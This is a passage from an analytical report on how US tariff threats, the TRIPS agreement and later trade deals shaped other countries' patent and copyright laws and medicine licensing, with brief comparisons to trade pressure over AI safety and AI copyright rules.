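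Domestic politics was the obstacle in Thailand. In 1988 members of the governing coalition revolted over a copyright bill that critics saw as a concession to Washington, and the prime minister dissolved parliament. In January 1989 the United States withdrew GSP preferences from Thai goods worth about $165 million a year. Exporters could still sell these goods at the normal tariff, so they lost much less than that. American companies then filed Section 301 petitions over copyright and drug patents. Thailand allowed patents on medicines in 1992 and passed a new copyright act in 1994. An appointed assembly, which had replaced the elected parliament after a military coup in 1991, passed the patent law. An elected parliament might have taken longer, as Brazil's did.

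India resisted the longest. The United States named it a priority foreign country in 1991 and withdrew tariff preferences on about $60 million of its drug and chemical exports the following year. India did not grant patents on medicines until 2005, when its extra time under TRIPS ran out. Sell notes that India and Brazil had well-developed patent institutions and a deliberate policy of keeping medicines off-patent, so they knew what they were being asked to give up. India's generic drug makers also had reason to defend the law, whereas in many smaller countries few officials understood what the American proposals would mean.

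Small, targeted penalties did not win quick concessions from Brazil or India. South Korea conceded within months, and it had much more to lose if the dispute escalated. In all these cases, though, the United States was also pressing for TRIPS. Sell argues that many developing countries eventually accepted TRIPS in the hope that common rules would end the bilateral threats.

### Three deadlines with China

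The United States threatened China with tariffs over intellectual property three times in the 1990s, and each time China signed an agreement at or near the deadline.

The first dispute with China was mainly about its laws. In 1991 USTR named China a priority foreign country and later threatened tariffs on about $1.5 billion of Chinese exports. In a January 1992 agreement, China promised to allow patents on medicines and chemicals and to join the main international copyright treaty, and it did both within about a year.

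The second dispute was about enforcement. By 1994 China had the laws, but it had 29 factories that could press about 75 million compact discs a year, and American officials put the domestic market at 5 million. Much of the output was illegal copies, and much of it was exported. In February 1995 USTR announced 100% tariffs on $1.08 billion of Chinese goods, and China published a retaliation list. On the day the tariffs were due to take effect, the two sides agreed on a detailed plan of raids, inspections and enforcement task forces.

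A year later most of the disc factories were still running. In May 1996 USTR threatened tariffs on about $2 billion of goods, and in June it dropped the threat after China closed 15 of the factories. American officials could check whether a factory had shut because it was a large building with imported machinery.

Tariff threats did less to stop copying in millions of homes and offices. More than 90% of the business software in use in China was still unlicensed in the early 2000s, according to the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that had an interest in reporting high figures. The United States escalated the dispute from 2018, using Section 301 to put tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese goods over technology transfer and intellectual property. In January 2020 China signed another agreement, with new commitments on trade secrets, patents and forced technology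 transfer. USTR wrote in 2026 that it was assessing China's failure to comply with some of these commitments.

### How often the threats worked

Elliott and Bayard (1994), in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy*, assessed 72 Section 301 cases concluded between 1975 and 1993, on all subjects from oilseeds to insurance. They judged that the United States had at least partly achieved its aims in about half of them. Sykes (1992) reviewed the statute's history and tentatively called it reasonably successful. That verdict is easier to accept if partial concessions count as success. The cases also suffer from selection bias.

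Elliott and Richardson used an updated and larger set of cases to test statistically which ones succeeded. Targets gave way more often if their exports to the United States made up a large share of their national income, or if they ran a large trade surplus with the United States. Both results fit the simple model, in which L, the loss from a tariff, grows with exports. A country with a surplus also has fewer imports from the United States to retaliate against.

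Elliott and Richardson also found that cases about discrimination against goods at the border were far more successful than cases about other practices. One ministry can abolish a quota on imported beef, and exporters notice within weeks if it doesn't. Patent and copyright protection depends on legislatures, courts, police and customs officers throughout the country, and so would AI safety rules, on a smaller scale. If this pattern holds outside their sample, the average success rate for Section 301 overstates what the same threats would achieve against a domestic regulation.

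That comparison is cruder than it looks, though. Intellectual property cases are hard because the United States wants lasting enforcement. A demand to drop an AI safety law also concerns a domestic rule, but a government could meet it with a single decision, as it could a demand to change a quota.

### Laws on the books and laws in use

China's agreements show how a country can comply only on paper without anyone planning to deceive. Negotiators in Beijing could promise raids, but local officials had to carry them out, and some of those officials depended on the factories for jobs and revenue. The political scientists Andrew Mertha and Robert Pahre have argued that negotiators on both sides anticipated this, which made agreement easier. China could accept stricter terms than it would have if it had expected to implement all of them, and American officials could announce a victory and return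 to the issue later.

If they are right, a country that threatens tariffs and insists on full enforcement from the start may get no agreement. Partial enforcement may still be worth having. China closed 15 disc factories, and its 1992 patent law gave foreign drug companies rights they could at least try to use in court.

USTR's complaints about Vietnam describe the same gap three decades later. It gave five grounds for naming Vietnam a priority foreign country, and most of them concern laws that Vietnam already has, according to the Federal Register:

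- Vietnam's criminal code provides for years in prison and substantial fines for copyright infringement, but defendants in recent cases received suspended sentences and fairly small fines.
- Since 2022 customs officers have had the power to hold suspected counterfeits without waiting for a complaint, but they have rarely used it.
- Vietnamese authorities reportedly took no significant action in the past three years against companies using unlicensed software.
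- The number of violations that inspectors found involving infringing goods and goods of unknown origin or poor quality fell by 50% in 2025, during a reorganisation of the government.

The last figure could also mean fewer violations, though USTR reports that counterfeit goods remain on open sale in the main cities. USTR is the accuser and relies partly on what companies told it. Still, it cites specific laws and powers, and Vietnam could refute those claims fairly easily if they were false.

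The statutes also have gaps. For instance, Vietnam amended its intellectual property law in 2022 to cover the theft of encrypted satellite signals but did not add a matching criminal penalty. Judged by its statutes alone, Vietnam would still appear to have done most of what the United States asked.

Countries sometimes adopt strict laws without a direct threat. Carolyn Deere's *The Implementation Game* (2009) studies how developing countries put TRIPS into effect. Sell cites it for the finding that some of the world's poorest countries, members of a regional patent organisation in Africa, adopted some of the strictest rules. One possible reason is that a strict patent law places little burden on a government at first if few people apply for patents and the courts rarely hear a case. But the law will be an obstacle if the country later wants to make or import cheap medicine.

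Enforcement can improve, too. In 2023, Bulgaria made it a crime to create the conditions for online piracy, for example by running sites that help people share pirated films. In January 2026, its police seized the country's five most popular piracy domains, searched 30 locations and arrested several people. USTR took Bulgaria off the Watch List three months later. A government can easily show seized domains and arrests to another government, but it is much harder to establish whether Bulgarians now watch fewer pirated films, because a blocked site can reappear under another name.

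Of the five countries the United States confronted in the cases above, only South Korea is absent from the 2026 lists. Brazil and Thailand are on the Watch List, and China and India are on the Priority Watch List. A country can improve its laws a great deal and still be listed, because USTR's demands have grown. USTR now objects to things that few people discussed in 1988, such as slow procedures for cancelling a trademark registered in bad faith.

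### Other reasons why countries changed their laws

South Korea is also the best example of an explanation other than threats, which is that countries enforce intellectual property law when their own industries want it. By the 2000s it had large electronics companies with thousands of patents, and film and music industries that were losing money to piracy, so these companies wanted protection for themselves. The threat of 1985 probably brought the new laws forward by some years, but domestic industry is a more plausible reason why South Korea went on to enforce them. In January 2026 its legislature tightened the copyright act again to cover people who knowingly post links to pirated content for commercial purposes.

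In countries without such industries, trained officials may have helped spread intellectual property law. TRIPS obliges rich countries to give technical help to poorer ones that ask for it, and the American, European and Japanese patent offices have taught examiners around the world to apply rules much like their own. In fiscal year 2025 the US patent office ran 77 programmes for more than 3,840 people, including over 3,370 officials from 46 countries and international organisations. Sell is suspicious of this help. Most patent applications in developing countries come from foreign companies, so a well-trained examiner there mostly grants rights to foreigners. The trainers also have little incentive to explain the exceptions that TRIPS allows.

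Governments also copy each other. Sell describes a sequence in which a powerful state blacklists a country, and officials there then imitate the approved model because they want their peers to see them as competent. This can work without a tariff, though it is hardly voluntary. It may explain why USTR maintains two lists that carry no automatic penalty.

Payments may also partly explain some of the apparent successes of US pressure. Park finds that developing countries under heavy US criticism were more likely to sign agreements with stricter patent and copyright rules when they also received more money. For democracies the money came as American aid, and for autocracies it came as loans to their private sector from the World Bank's investment arm.

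Researchers cannot easily separate these causes, because the United States tends to apply them to the same country at the same time. Bulgarian police attended American training courses while their country was on the Watch List, and Bulgaria, as an EU member, also has to enforce EU copyright rules. The evidence that threats worked is strongest where a government acted just before a deadline, as China did three times, and where the result was a statute or a closed factory. Training and domestic demand seem at least as important as threats for the slower work of courts and inspectors.

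### The 2026 report

Countries still change their intellectual property laws around the time of trade agreements and reviews with the United States. Argentina signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February 2026 and in March repealed guidelines that had led its patent office to reject whole categories of drug patents. In April, shortly before a scheduled review of the North American trade agreement, Mexico issued rules to protect the test data that companies submit to get drugs approved. The US Trade Representative moved both countries down from the Priority Watch List to the Watch List. It added the EU to the Watch List, citing a new pharmaceutical law, rules on regional food names and legislation affecting digital copyright.

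The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) proposed a work plan on intellectual property to Vietnam in 2020 and a revised one in 2023, and says Vietnam made no meaningful progress on either. Vietnam's government asked for a more balanced assessment of its efforts. When USTR opened the investigation, it conceded that Vietnam had recently taken some steps (USTR, 2026).

But better copyright enforcement would not free Vietnam from American tariffs. Its exports already face a general tariff of 12.5%, which the United States imposed in July 2026 after finding that Vietnam did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to The Nation Thailand's *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026). A further investigation concerns excess manufacturing capacity. In November, Vietnam's trade ministry said the United States had proposed additional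 tariffs of up to 35%, which might fall to 20% with a trade agreement, as VietNamNet's *US proposes additional tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods* (2026) reports. That proposal did not come from the intellectual property case. Vietnam therefore cannot easily tell how much stricter copyright enforcement, such as jailing website operators, would lower its tariffs.

Lobbying in Washington adds to the doubt about whether acting on piracy would spare Vietnam from tariffs. American producers of steel, seafood, plywood and solar panels have asked USTR for new duties on Vietnam. They compete with Vietnamese imports, so they would lose from a settlement that protected Hollywood and removed the tariffs. Makers of shoes, clothes and consumer goods oppose new tariffs, as do Tesla and Samsung. JETRO suggests that the administration may be using the investigation partly to replace the emergency tariffs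 that the Supreme Court struck down, in which case Vietnam may get a tariff whatever it does about piracy.

The 2026 report also includes a short passage on AI, in which USTR writes that the United States supports voluntary licensing of copyrighted works and legal frameworks for AI development that respect copyright, and will keep monitoring the subject. The passage names no country and makes no threat, but rights holders still welcomed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* summary calls it an affirmative stance, and a senior official of the record industry's trade association praised it in RIAA's *USTR Special 301 Report Upholds Intellectual Property as US Trade Priority* (2026).

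AI developers train their models on books, songs and articles, and KEI told the review that governments around the world are hastily reworking their copyright laws in response. Some countries let developers copy works for training without permission. USTR could list such an exception as inadequate protection, under the same procedure it has used against pirated discs. That would be pressure over an AI law, but one about who gets paid for training data rather than about severe risks.

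American industry is also divided over AI and copyright. Record companies and publishers want developers to pay for licences, while many AI developers would prefer a broad exception. In the 1980s, according to Sell, no well-organised domestic group opposed the campaign for stronger intellectual property rules abroad, so US negotiators did not have to weaken their demands before talks began. On AI and copyright, they would probably have to resolve the domestic disagreement first.

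## Intellectual property rules written into trade agreements

Tariff threats changed laws one country at a time, and the United States had to keep monitoring each country. In the mid-1980s, American companies began to press for a single treaty that would bind nearly every trading nation. They got it in 1994, after negotiators put patents and copyright into the same talks as textiles and farm goods.

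In issue linkage, a government accepts a rule that harms it in one field in exchange for a gain in another. Suppose a country that exports clothing would lose $100 million a year by granting drug patents, and a rich country would gain $80 million a year from them. If the rich country opened its clothing market, the exporter would gain $150 million a year and the rich country would lose $60 million. Neither government would make its concession alone. If they make both, the exporter gains a net $50 million a year and the rich country $20 million.

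The rich country can also use linkage by threatening to take away existing trade. If that trade is worth $120 million a year to the exporter, the exporter will grant the patents and receive nothing new in return.

### From a business committee to TRIPS

Intellectual property already had its own treaties and United Nations agency, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). The main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, let each country decide what could be patented and for how long. In the mid-1980s more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines, according to the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), a talk by Carlos Correa, who worked on the negotiations for Argentina's government. Developing countries were trying to loosen the convention further, and each country had one vote in WIPO.

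The United States preferred to negotiate in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO. GATT allowed retaliation against a member that broke its rules, and American negotiators could offer tariff cuts there. But an attempt to add a code against counterfeit goods had failed in 1979, when only the European Community supported it.

In early 1986 the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, told the heads of IBM and Pfizer that European and Japanese governments were under no pressure from their own industries to support an agreement on intellectual property. The two men recruited other chief executives and formed the Intellectual Property Committee. Sell lists its 13 members, including Merck, Monsanto, General Motors and Warner Communications. American film, music and publishing companies had been reluctant because they feared negotiators would trade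 their interests away. They supported the plan on condition that Washington kept its power to threaten tariffs under Section 301.

Watal (2025) recalls in *TRIPS Side Event* that by 1988 industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan had drafted a legal text very close to the final TRIPS agreement. Watal negotiated for India in 1989 and 1990, when non-governmental groups that might have offered other drafts were mostly absent.

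The Uruguay Round trade talks moved forward or stalled as a package. Much of the detail comes from *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015), a WTO collection of negotiators' own accounts.

| Date | Intellectual property | Linked subjects |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | Ministers agree to negotiate on counterfeit goods and, in vague terms, on other rules | Agriculture, textiles and services are also on the agenda |
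| December 1988 | No agreement on how far the rules should go | Latin American farm exporters reject the offer on agriculture, and the meeting breaks down |
| April 1989 | Developing countries agree to negotiate full standards and enforcement | The same deal covers agriculture and textiles |
| December 1990 | About 25 key issues remain open | Talks on agriculture collapse again |
| December 1991 | A nearly final text | GATT's director-general presents drafts on all subjects |
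| April 1994 | Governments sign TRIPS | They sign it together with the agreement creating the WTO |

When the agriculture talks collapsed in 1990, Argentina's minister burst into the room where the TRIPS negotiators were meeting and stopped their work. Argentina had a large drug industry that relied partly on copying, and the government would not discuss patents while the country's farmers were getting nothing.

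Fourteen developing countries submitted their own draft in May 1990. It would have let each country decide how long patents lasted and let anyone make a patented medicine under licence. By then they had little chance of getting such a text, but they could exploit disagreements among the rich countries. The United States wanted to allow compulsory licences on only a few grounds. These licences let someone use a patent without its owner's consent. India proposed setting conditions for them instead of listing permitted grounds, and Canada, Japan and the European Community supported it. The Doha Declaration of 2001 later confirmed that governments may choose the grounds themselves. Developing countries and New Zealand also kept a fixed period of exclusive rights over drug companies' test data out of the agreement.

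### One signature for the whole package

The Uruguay Round ended as a single undertaking, so members had to accept nearly all its agreements together. In the previous round, countries could sign some of the side agreements and ignore others. The new package included a legally separate version of GATT. Adrian Otten, who ran the GATT secretariat's work on TRIPS, points out in Watal and Taubman that a government that stayed out would lose the trade rights it already had. A country could therefore no longer refuse drug patents and keep its old tariff terms.

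TRIPS gave rich countries one year to comply and developing countries five. Developing countries that had no product patents in a field, such as medicines, got five more years for that field, until January 2005. That was also the deadline for rich countries to end their quotas on textiles and clothing, and Otten writes that this was no coincidence. The poorest countries got longer, and WTO members have since extended their deadline several times.

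The extra time for medicines was less useful than it appeared. From 1995 countries had to accept patent applications for medicines and store them in a "mailbox" for later examination. If a new drug takes about eight years to get from application to market, a country that accepted applications only from 2005 could have copied drugs launched up to about 2013. The mailbox moved that cutoff to about 2003. Countries also had to give some of these drugs exclusive marketing rights before examining their patent applications. Indian companies could continue to copy drugs whose applications dated from before 1995, but for newer inventions A.V. Ganesan, India's chief negotiator, is right to complain that developing countries did not get "a single day of transition period".

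Under WTO dispute settlement, a member that ignored a ruling on TRIPS risked tariffs on unrelated goods. The United States complained in 1996 that India had no secure legal basis for its mailbox for patent applications, and it won the following year. India changed its law in 1999 without facing retaliation.

The procedure also gave developing countries leverage. In 2009, WTO arbitrators allowed Brazil to respond to US cotton subsidies partly by suspending protection for US intellectual property. The United States settled by agreeing to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers.

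### Coercion or a bargain

Sell argues that the United States won by changing what would happen to countries that refused. At first Brazil and India thought they were choosing between rules in GATT and the looser rules in WIPO. By the late 1980s, they faced a series of American tariff threats if they rejected rules in GATT. Correa also concludes that coercion explains the outcome better than negotiation among equals. He recalls that a junior diplomat in Geneva might have to negotiate with the director of the US Copyright Office.

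Ganesan largely agrees about India, and in Watal and Taubman he calls American pressure the "prime reason" India changed its position in April 1989. Indian clothing exporters, who would have paid the threatened tariffs, asked why they should suffer for a dispute over medicines. The threats also made it harder for countries to cooperate. Watal tried to build an alliance on compulsory licences, but governments in Southeast Asia and Latin America were wary of angering Washington.

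Coercion is less convincing as an explanation of what TRIPS contains, because the United States did not get the limits on compulsory licences or the exclusive rights over test data that it wanted. The coercion explanation also leaves out domestic changes in Argentina, Brazil and India, where new governments in 1989, 1990 and 1991 respectively were opening their economies and wanted foreign investment. Many signatories had never faced a Section 301 case.

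In the rival account, developing countries accepted patents in return for access to markets for textiles and farm goods. This account fits Brazil fairly well. Its negotiator, Piragibe dos Santos Tarragô, writes that the government elected in 1989 used its acceptance of drug patents to bargain over agriculture. It did so even though an industry association there expected the new patent law to add more than $500 million to Brazil's import bill.

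The view that developing countries accepted TRIPS as part of a bargain is hard to square with how little they got in return. The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, a briefing by Peter Drahos with John Braithwaite, argues that the agriculture agreement gave developing countries nothing like the benefits that TRIPS gave the United States and Europe. On textiles, importing countries could keep 49% of the trade (measured by 1990 volume) under the old system until the last day of the ten-year phase-out. Countries that exported little clothing or food got even less. Developing countries may still have signed willingly, because the single undertaking made refusal so damaging. *In the shadow of law or power*, a study of GATT and WTO bargaining, finds that powerful members used their power to conclude trade rounds, despite the formal rule of consensus.

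The threats and the offers both became more serious in 1988 and 1989, so the timing does not settle the argument. India's decision looks closer to coercion. Brazil's was a mixture of coercion and exchange, as Brazil was under American tariffs at the time. Much of the evidence also comes from officials explaining why they signed. They have a reason to say they had no choice if the press attacked them at home, or to describe a fair exchange if they are writing in a WTO book.

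A package on AI safety would be hard to build in the same way. Otten thinks that governments made large concessions because they feared losing the trading system, and that the prospect of new benefits is a much weaker incentive. WTO members have not completed another full round of negotiations since the Uruguay Round.

### What later agreements added

American drug companies regarded TRIPS as a minimum. The United States then sought the terms it had failed to get in TRIPS from individual countries or small groups. These additional terms are known as TRIPS-plus, and studies cited by Park find them in every US preferential trade agreement after 1999.

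CAFTA-DR, which the United States signed in 2004 with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, is a typical example.

| Subject | TRIPS | CAFTA-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Test data for new products | Protection against "unfair commercial use", with no fixed period | At least five years of exclusivity for medicines and ten for farm chemicals |
| Slow patent offices | No extension required | A longer patent if the grant takes over five years from filing, or three from the request for examination, whichever is later |
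| Slow approval of medicines | No extension required | A longer patent to make up for unreasonable loss of time |
| Approval of generic copies | No link to patents | No marketing of a copy during the patent without the owner's consent |
| Copyright | Usually the author's life plus 50 years | Life plus 70 years |
| Digital locks on films and software | No rule | A ban on breaking them |
| Penalty for a breach | Retaliation authorised by the WTO | Suspension of trade benefits or a yearly payment, after a ruling by a CAFTA-DR panel |

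Data exclusivity clauses bar regulators, for a fixed period, from relying on the original company's clinical trials to approve a generic drug. Normally, the generic's maker shows that its product is equivalent to the original, and the regulator uses those trials as evidence that the drug is safe and works. Under data exclusivity, the generic company must wait or repeat the trials. Repeating them is expensive and exposes patients to an experiment whose answer is already known. The clause applies even if nobody has patented the drug in that country, so it can create a monopoly without a patent.

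The EU asks for similar rules, though its agreements vary. Its 2010 agreement with South Korea requires at least five years of data exclusivity and allows up to five extra years of patent protection for time lost in approval. Its 2012 agreement with Colombia and Peru gives medicines five years of exclusivity and farm chemicals ten, but makes the patent extension optional.

Countries accept these clauses mainly for access to a large market. Aid may help too, as Park argues, but the evidence is fragile because it depends on a regression that uses an instrumental variable. In Park's simplest regression, doubling American aid did not make democracies more likely to sign at most levels of US criticism.

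A bilateral concession on intellectual property also benefits companies from countries that took no part in the deal. Most-favoured-nation treatment in TRIPS obliges a member that gives an advantage to the nationals of one country to give it to the nationals of all other members. GATT lets countries keep tariff cuts within a free trade agreement, but TRIPS has no such exception for new agreements. When Guatemala promised data exclusivity to American drug companies, it therefore had to offer the same to Swiss and Japanese ones, although other countries do not have to adopt Guatemala's law. The concession costs Guatemala more than it would if only American companies benefited. A duty to assess AI models would not spread in this way, since it gives foreign developers no advantage to claim.

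### Effects on prices, investment and research

Before India introduced patents on medicines, economists expected the patents to be very costly. Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006) used Indian sales data on one family of antibiotics to estimate how buyers switch between brands, then simulated removing the local versions from the market. India lost about $305 million a year in the simulation, mostly through higher costs and less choice for patients, while foreign producers gained only about $20 million. But the simulation removed drugs that were already on sale, and TRIPS did not require India to grant patents on old drugs.

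Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016) studied the period after 2005 by comparing sales of individual drugs before and after the Indian patent office ruled on them. A patent raised the price by only 3–6% on average, though the rise was larger for newer drugs and those with a single producer. The quantities sold hardly changed. India had softened the effect by refusing patents on minor changes to known medicines and by letting some existing producers continue in return for a royalty. A country with less legal expertise might see larger price increases.

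Free copying also gave India fewer new drugs than its defenders often assume. Companies introduced 653 new drugs worldwide between 1983 and 1997, and Indian firms brought only 72 of them (11%) to the Indian market, according to Ganesan in Watal and Taubman. Indian firms could copy almost any new drug but found most of them not worth selling.

Kyle and Qian (2014) found something similar in 60 countries between 2000 and 2013. Companies were unlikely to launch a new drug in a country where it had no patent. Patented drugs cost more but also sold more, and the extra cost was smaller in poorer countries. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016) followed 642 new drugs in 76 countries and found that longer patent protection brought earlier launches and that price controls delayed them. These results favour stronger protection, at least for patients who can afford the new drug.

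There is also evidence that patents attract technology. Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006) studied American multinationals before and after patent reforms in 16 countries between 1982 and 1999. Foreign subsidiaries paid their parent companies more for technology after the reforms, and the increase exceeded 30% in multinationals that relied heavily on patents. The parents may have charged more for the same technology, but the subsidiaries also spent more on research.

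Qian (2007) compared countries that introduced drug patents between 1978 and 2002 with similar countries that did not. The study found that patents alone did not increase domestic drug innovation, though innovation did rise in countries that were richer, better educated and economically freer.

Evidence on the TRIPS-plus clauses themselves is thinner. Oxfam, which campaigned against them, studied Jordan after its 2000 trade agreement with the United States. Its 2007 report *All Costs, No Benefits* found that at least 79% of 103 recently launched medicines with no patent in Jordan had no generic competitor. Oxfam blamed data exclusivity. But Indian companies chose to copy few new drugs, so some of these medicines would probably have had no competitor anyway, and the figure overstates the effect of the clause.

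### Why treaty rules last

A government can repeal an ordinary patent law, but it cannot leave TRIPS without leaving the WTO. Most amendments to TRIPS must be accepted by two-thirds of the members, and a change to its most-favoured-nation rule must be accepted by all of them. Members have amended TRIPS once, to help countries that cannot make their own medicines. They agreed on the change in 2005, and it took effect in 2017.

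Bilateral rules can outlast the policy of the country that demanded them. In May 2007 the Bush administration and Democratic leaders in Congress agreed to soften the drug clauses in pending agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama. Patent extensions for slow drug approval became optional, and regulators no longer had to block generics because of a patent. The CAFTA-DR countries, which had already signed, kept the stricter terms.

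Rules are easier to drop before a treaty takes effect. The United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among 12 countries, in January 2017, before it entered into force. The other 11 went ahead but suspended 22 provisions, including those on data exclusivity and patent extensions. Several of these countries had apparently accepted the suspended provisions only to gain access to the American market.

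AI safety rules in a trade agreement would be similarly hard to revise. For instance, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could stay in the text long after developers learned to build dangerous models with much less computation.

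## Trade pressure to block medicine licences and rival food-name rules

TRIPS requires countries to grant patents, but it also lets governments limit them. A government can issue a compulsory licence for a patented medicine, usually in return for a royalty to the patent owner. It can also allow parallel imports, in which a buyer purchases the owner's product in a country where it is cheap and resells it where it is expensive. From 1997 the United States put trade pressure on several countries that used these options or passed laws permitting them. This pressure was meant to stop governments from using a lawful power, so it is a closer parallel to a demand not to pass an AI safety law than the earlier campaign for new patent laws.

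### South Africa's medicines law

By the late 1990s about three million South Africans had HIV, and few could afford the drugs that kept patients alive in rich countries. In 1997 Nelson Mandela's government proposed changes to the Medicines Act to lower prices. Multinational Monitor's *Aids Drugs for Africa* reports that the government at first wanted only to authorise parallel imports. A senior official later complained that the same product cost twice as much in South Africa as in neighbouring Botswana.

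*US State Dept on bullying S Africa over essential medicines law* (Love, 1999) reproduces a State Department report to Congress on the US response to the law. The US embassy spoke against the draft at a parliamentary hearing in June 1997, and legislators withdrew it. In October they passed a version with a new clause, Section 15C, which US officials considered worse because they thought its vague wording might let the health minister set patents aside altogether. The minister, Nkosazana Zuma, repeatedly said she had no such plan, but the United States wanted the clause repealed or rewritten. It also objected to parallel imports, although, according to the report, TRIPS kept disputes about them out of WTO dispute settlement.

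In April 1998 USTR put South Africa on the Special 301 Watch List, partly because other countries might copy the law. Two months later the White House held back tariff preferences South Africa had requested for four products. South Africa kept all its existing trade terms, so in the earlier model the United States withheld a reward (R) but never imposed a loss (L).

Meanwhile, about 40 drug companies and their South African association had sued to overturn the law. South Africa asked the US government to persuade the companies to drop the case. US officials refused, partly because they did not want to weaken the companies' leverage.

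Gellman (2000) reconstructed the private talks in *A Conflict of Health and Profit* for the Washington Post. In August 1998, Vice President Al Gore offered Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's deputy president, a compromise that would allow parallel imports if Washington had a right to approve them. The drug companies wanted the law gone, and Mbeki's government rejected the offer too.

In March 1999 USTR proposed moving South Africa up to the Priority Watch List, but Gore's office, the National Security Council staff and health officials blocked the plan. Gore's staff then negotiated a settlement in which South Africa would reaffirm its commitment to international patent rules and the United States would drop its objections to the law. The proposed settlement reached the trade representative, Charlene Barshefsky, on 14 June. Two days later Gore announced his run for president, and AIDS activists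 disrupted the speech and later campaign events, with banners reading "Gore's Greed Kills". Barshefsky signed the settlement within days.

Gore's security adviser, Leon Fuerth, denied that the protests caused the change. The dates support him on the terms of the settlement, which existed before the first protest at a campaign event. But it was still unsigned, and opponents were lobbying Barshefsky to reject it. She also credited the activists with making her office aware of how severe the AIDS crisis was. The protests probably determined when the United States gave way, and perhaps whether it did.

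In May 2000 President Clinton issued an executive order extending the new policy to AIDS drugs throughout sub-Saharan Africa. Public Citizen's *2024 Special 301 Review Post Hearing Comment* (2024) points out that the order treats intellectual property protection as adequate if it complies with TRIPS.

The companies continued their lawsuit without American support. *Taking on Goliath*, a history by the South African legal group SECTION27, describes how the Treatment Action Campaign, which fought for affordable HIV treatment, joined the case in 2001 and argued that it concerned the rights of people with HIV. On 5 March about 5,000 people marched past the court in Pretoria. An Indian manufacturer had announced that it could supply AIDS drugs for about a dollar a day, which made the companies' prices harder to defend. The companies dropped the suit unconditionally in April, according to MSF Access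 Campaign's *1998 Big Pharma versus Nelson Mandela*.

South Africa then made little use of its victory. Mbeki, by now president, had decided in March against declaring AIDS a national emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *South Africa Again Gives the World a Conscience* attributed this to worry about the country's reputation and foreign investors. But Mbeki also doubted the established science of AIDS, and his health minister said after the victory that the government did not plan to use the drugs. A national treatment programme began only in 2004. Twenty years after the law passed, SECTION27 found that the government had never used Section 15C to import a cheaper medicine. By then 4.2 million South Africans were taking AIDS drugs, and the government had lowered the prices by other means.

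### Brazil and Thailand

Brazil had given AIDS patients free drugs since 1996, and its state laboratories made many of them. Its patent law also let the government license a patent if the owner did not manufacture the product in Brazil within three years. In May 2000 the United States challenged this clause at the WTO. The clause covered every industry, and US officials said they were not attacking the AIDS programme, but Brazil argued it needed the clause to bargain over drug prices. The United States withdrew the complaint in June 2001, on the first day of a United Nations conference on AIDS. In return Brazil promised only to hold talks before using the clause against an American patent holder.

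During the dispute, Brazil also threatened to license particular AIDS drugs. Its laboratories made the threat believable, and two companies cut their prices. Thailand went further and issued licences for two AIDS drugs, a heart drug and four cancer drugs between November 2006 and January 2008, under a government installed after a military coup.

| Country and date | Drug (company) | What the government did | What happened to the price |
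|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, March 2001 | Indinavir and efavirenz, for HIV (Merck) | Threatened a licence | Merck cut it by about 65% and 59% |
| Brazil, August 2001 | Nelfinavir, for HIV (Roche) | Announced a licence, then dropped it | Roche cut it by 40% |
| Brazil, May 2007 | Efavirenz (Merck) | Issued a licence | From $1.59 a pill to about $0.45 |
| Thailand, November 2006 | Efavirenz (Merck) | Issued a licence | From about 1,400 baht a month to 650 |
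| Thailand, January 2007 | Kaletra, for HIV (Abbott) | Issued a licence | Abbott cut its own price from $2,200 a year to $1,000 |
| Thailand, January 2007 | Clopidogrel, for heart disease (Sanofi) | Issued a licence | Fell by more than 90% |

Abbott offered its lower price to about 40 other countries, so Thailand's licence also helped patients elsewhere. Yamabhai and colleagues (2011), who worked for a Thai government research programme, estimated that the seven licences would bring the drugs to about 84,000 more patients over five years.

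Thailand also faced more retaliation than Brazil. In April 2007 USTR moved Thailand to the Priority Watch List, acknowledging that WTO rules allow such licences but criticising the country for a lack of transparency. Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there, including a version of Kaletra that did not need refrigeration. In July the United States ended tariff preferences on three Thai products, including gold jewellery. US officials said that imports had exceeded the programme's normal limits, while many Thais suspected punishment for the licences, which Thailand nevertheless kept.

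Brazil licensed efavirenz days after USTR had moved Thailand to a higher watch list, yet Brazil was still on the lower one the following year. Brazil had bargained with Merck for months and licensed one AIDS drug. Thailand's licences also covered drugs for heart disease and cancer, which have much larger sales in rich countries, and companies complained that Thailand had not negotiated first. TRIPS does not require negotiations when a government licenses a drug for its own non-commercial use, so politics probably explains the difference in treatment better than law does.

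### The Doha Declaration

In November 2001 WTO ministers in Doha adopted a declaration on TRIPS and public health. African governments had pressed for it after the South African lawsuit, with support from Brazil and India. The United States was in an awkward position because a few weeks earlier, after someone sent anthrax through the American post, its health secretary had threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer had nearly halved the drug's price.

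The declaration states that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Each government may choose the grounds for a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency. In an emergency, it can license a patent without first negotiating with the owner. Each government may also set its own rules on parallel imports, which settled the American objection to that part of South Africa's law.

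Ministers postponed deciding how countries without drug factories could get medicines made under licence. The power to license a factory is of little use to these countries, and TRIPS required licensed factories abroad to supply mainly their own market. WTO members agreed on an exception in 2003 and later wrote it into TRIPS. In its first 20 years, the exception led to only one completed import, an AIDS drug that Rwanda bought from Canada.

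The declaration helps a government defend itself in a WTO case, but it does not bind USTR. In 2016 Colombia considered issuing a licence for the leukaemia drug Glivec. Its diplomats in Washington warned in letters that later leaked that a licence might endanger about $450 million in American aid for the country's peace process. Colombia lowered the drug's price by decree instead of issuing a licence. Without the leak, outsiders would have had little sign of American pressure.

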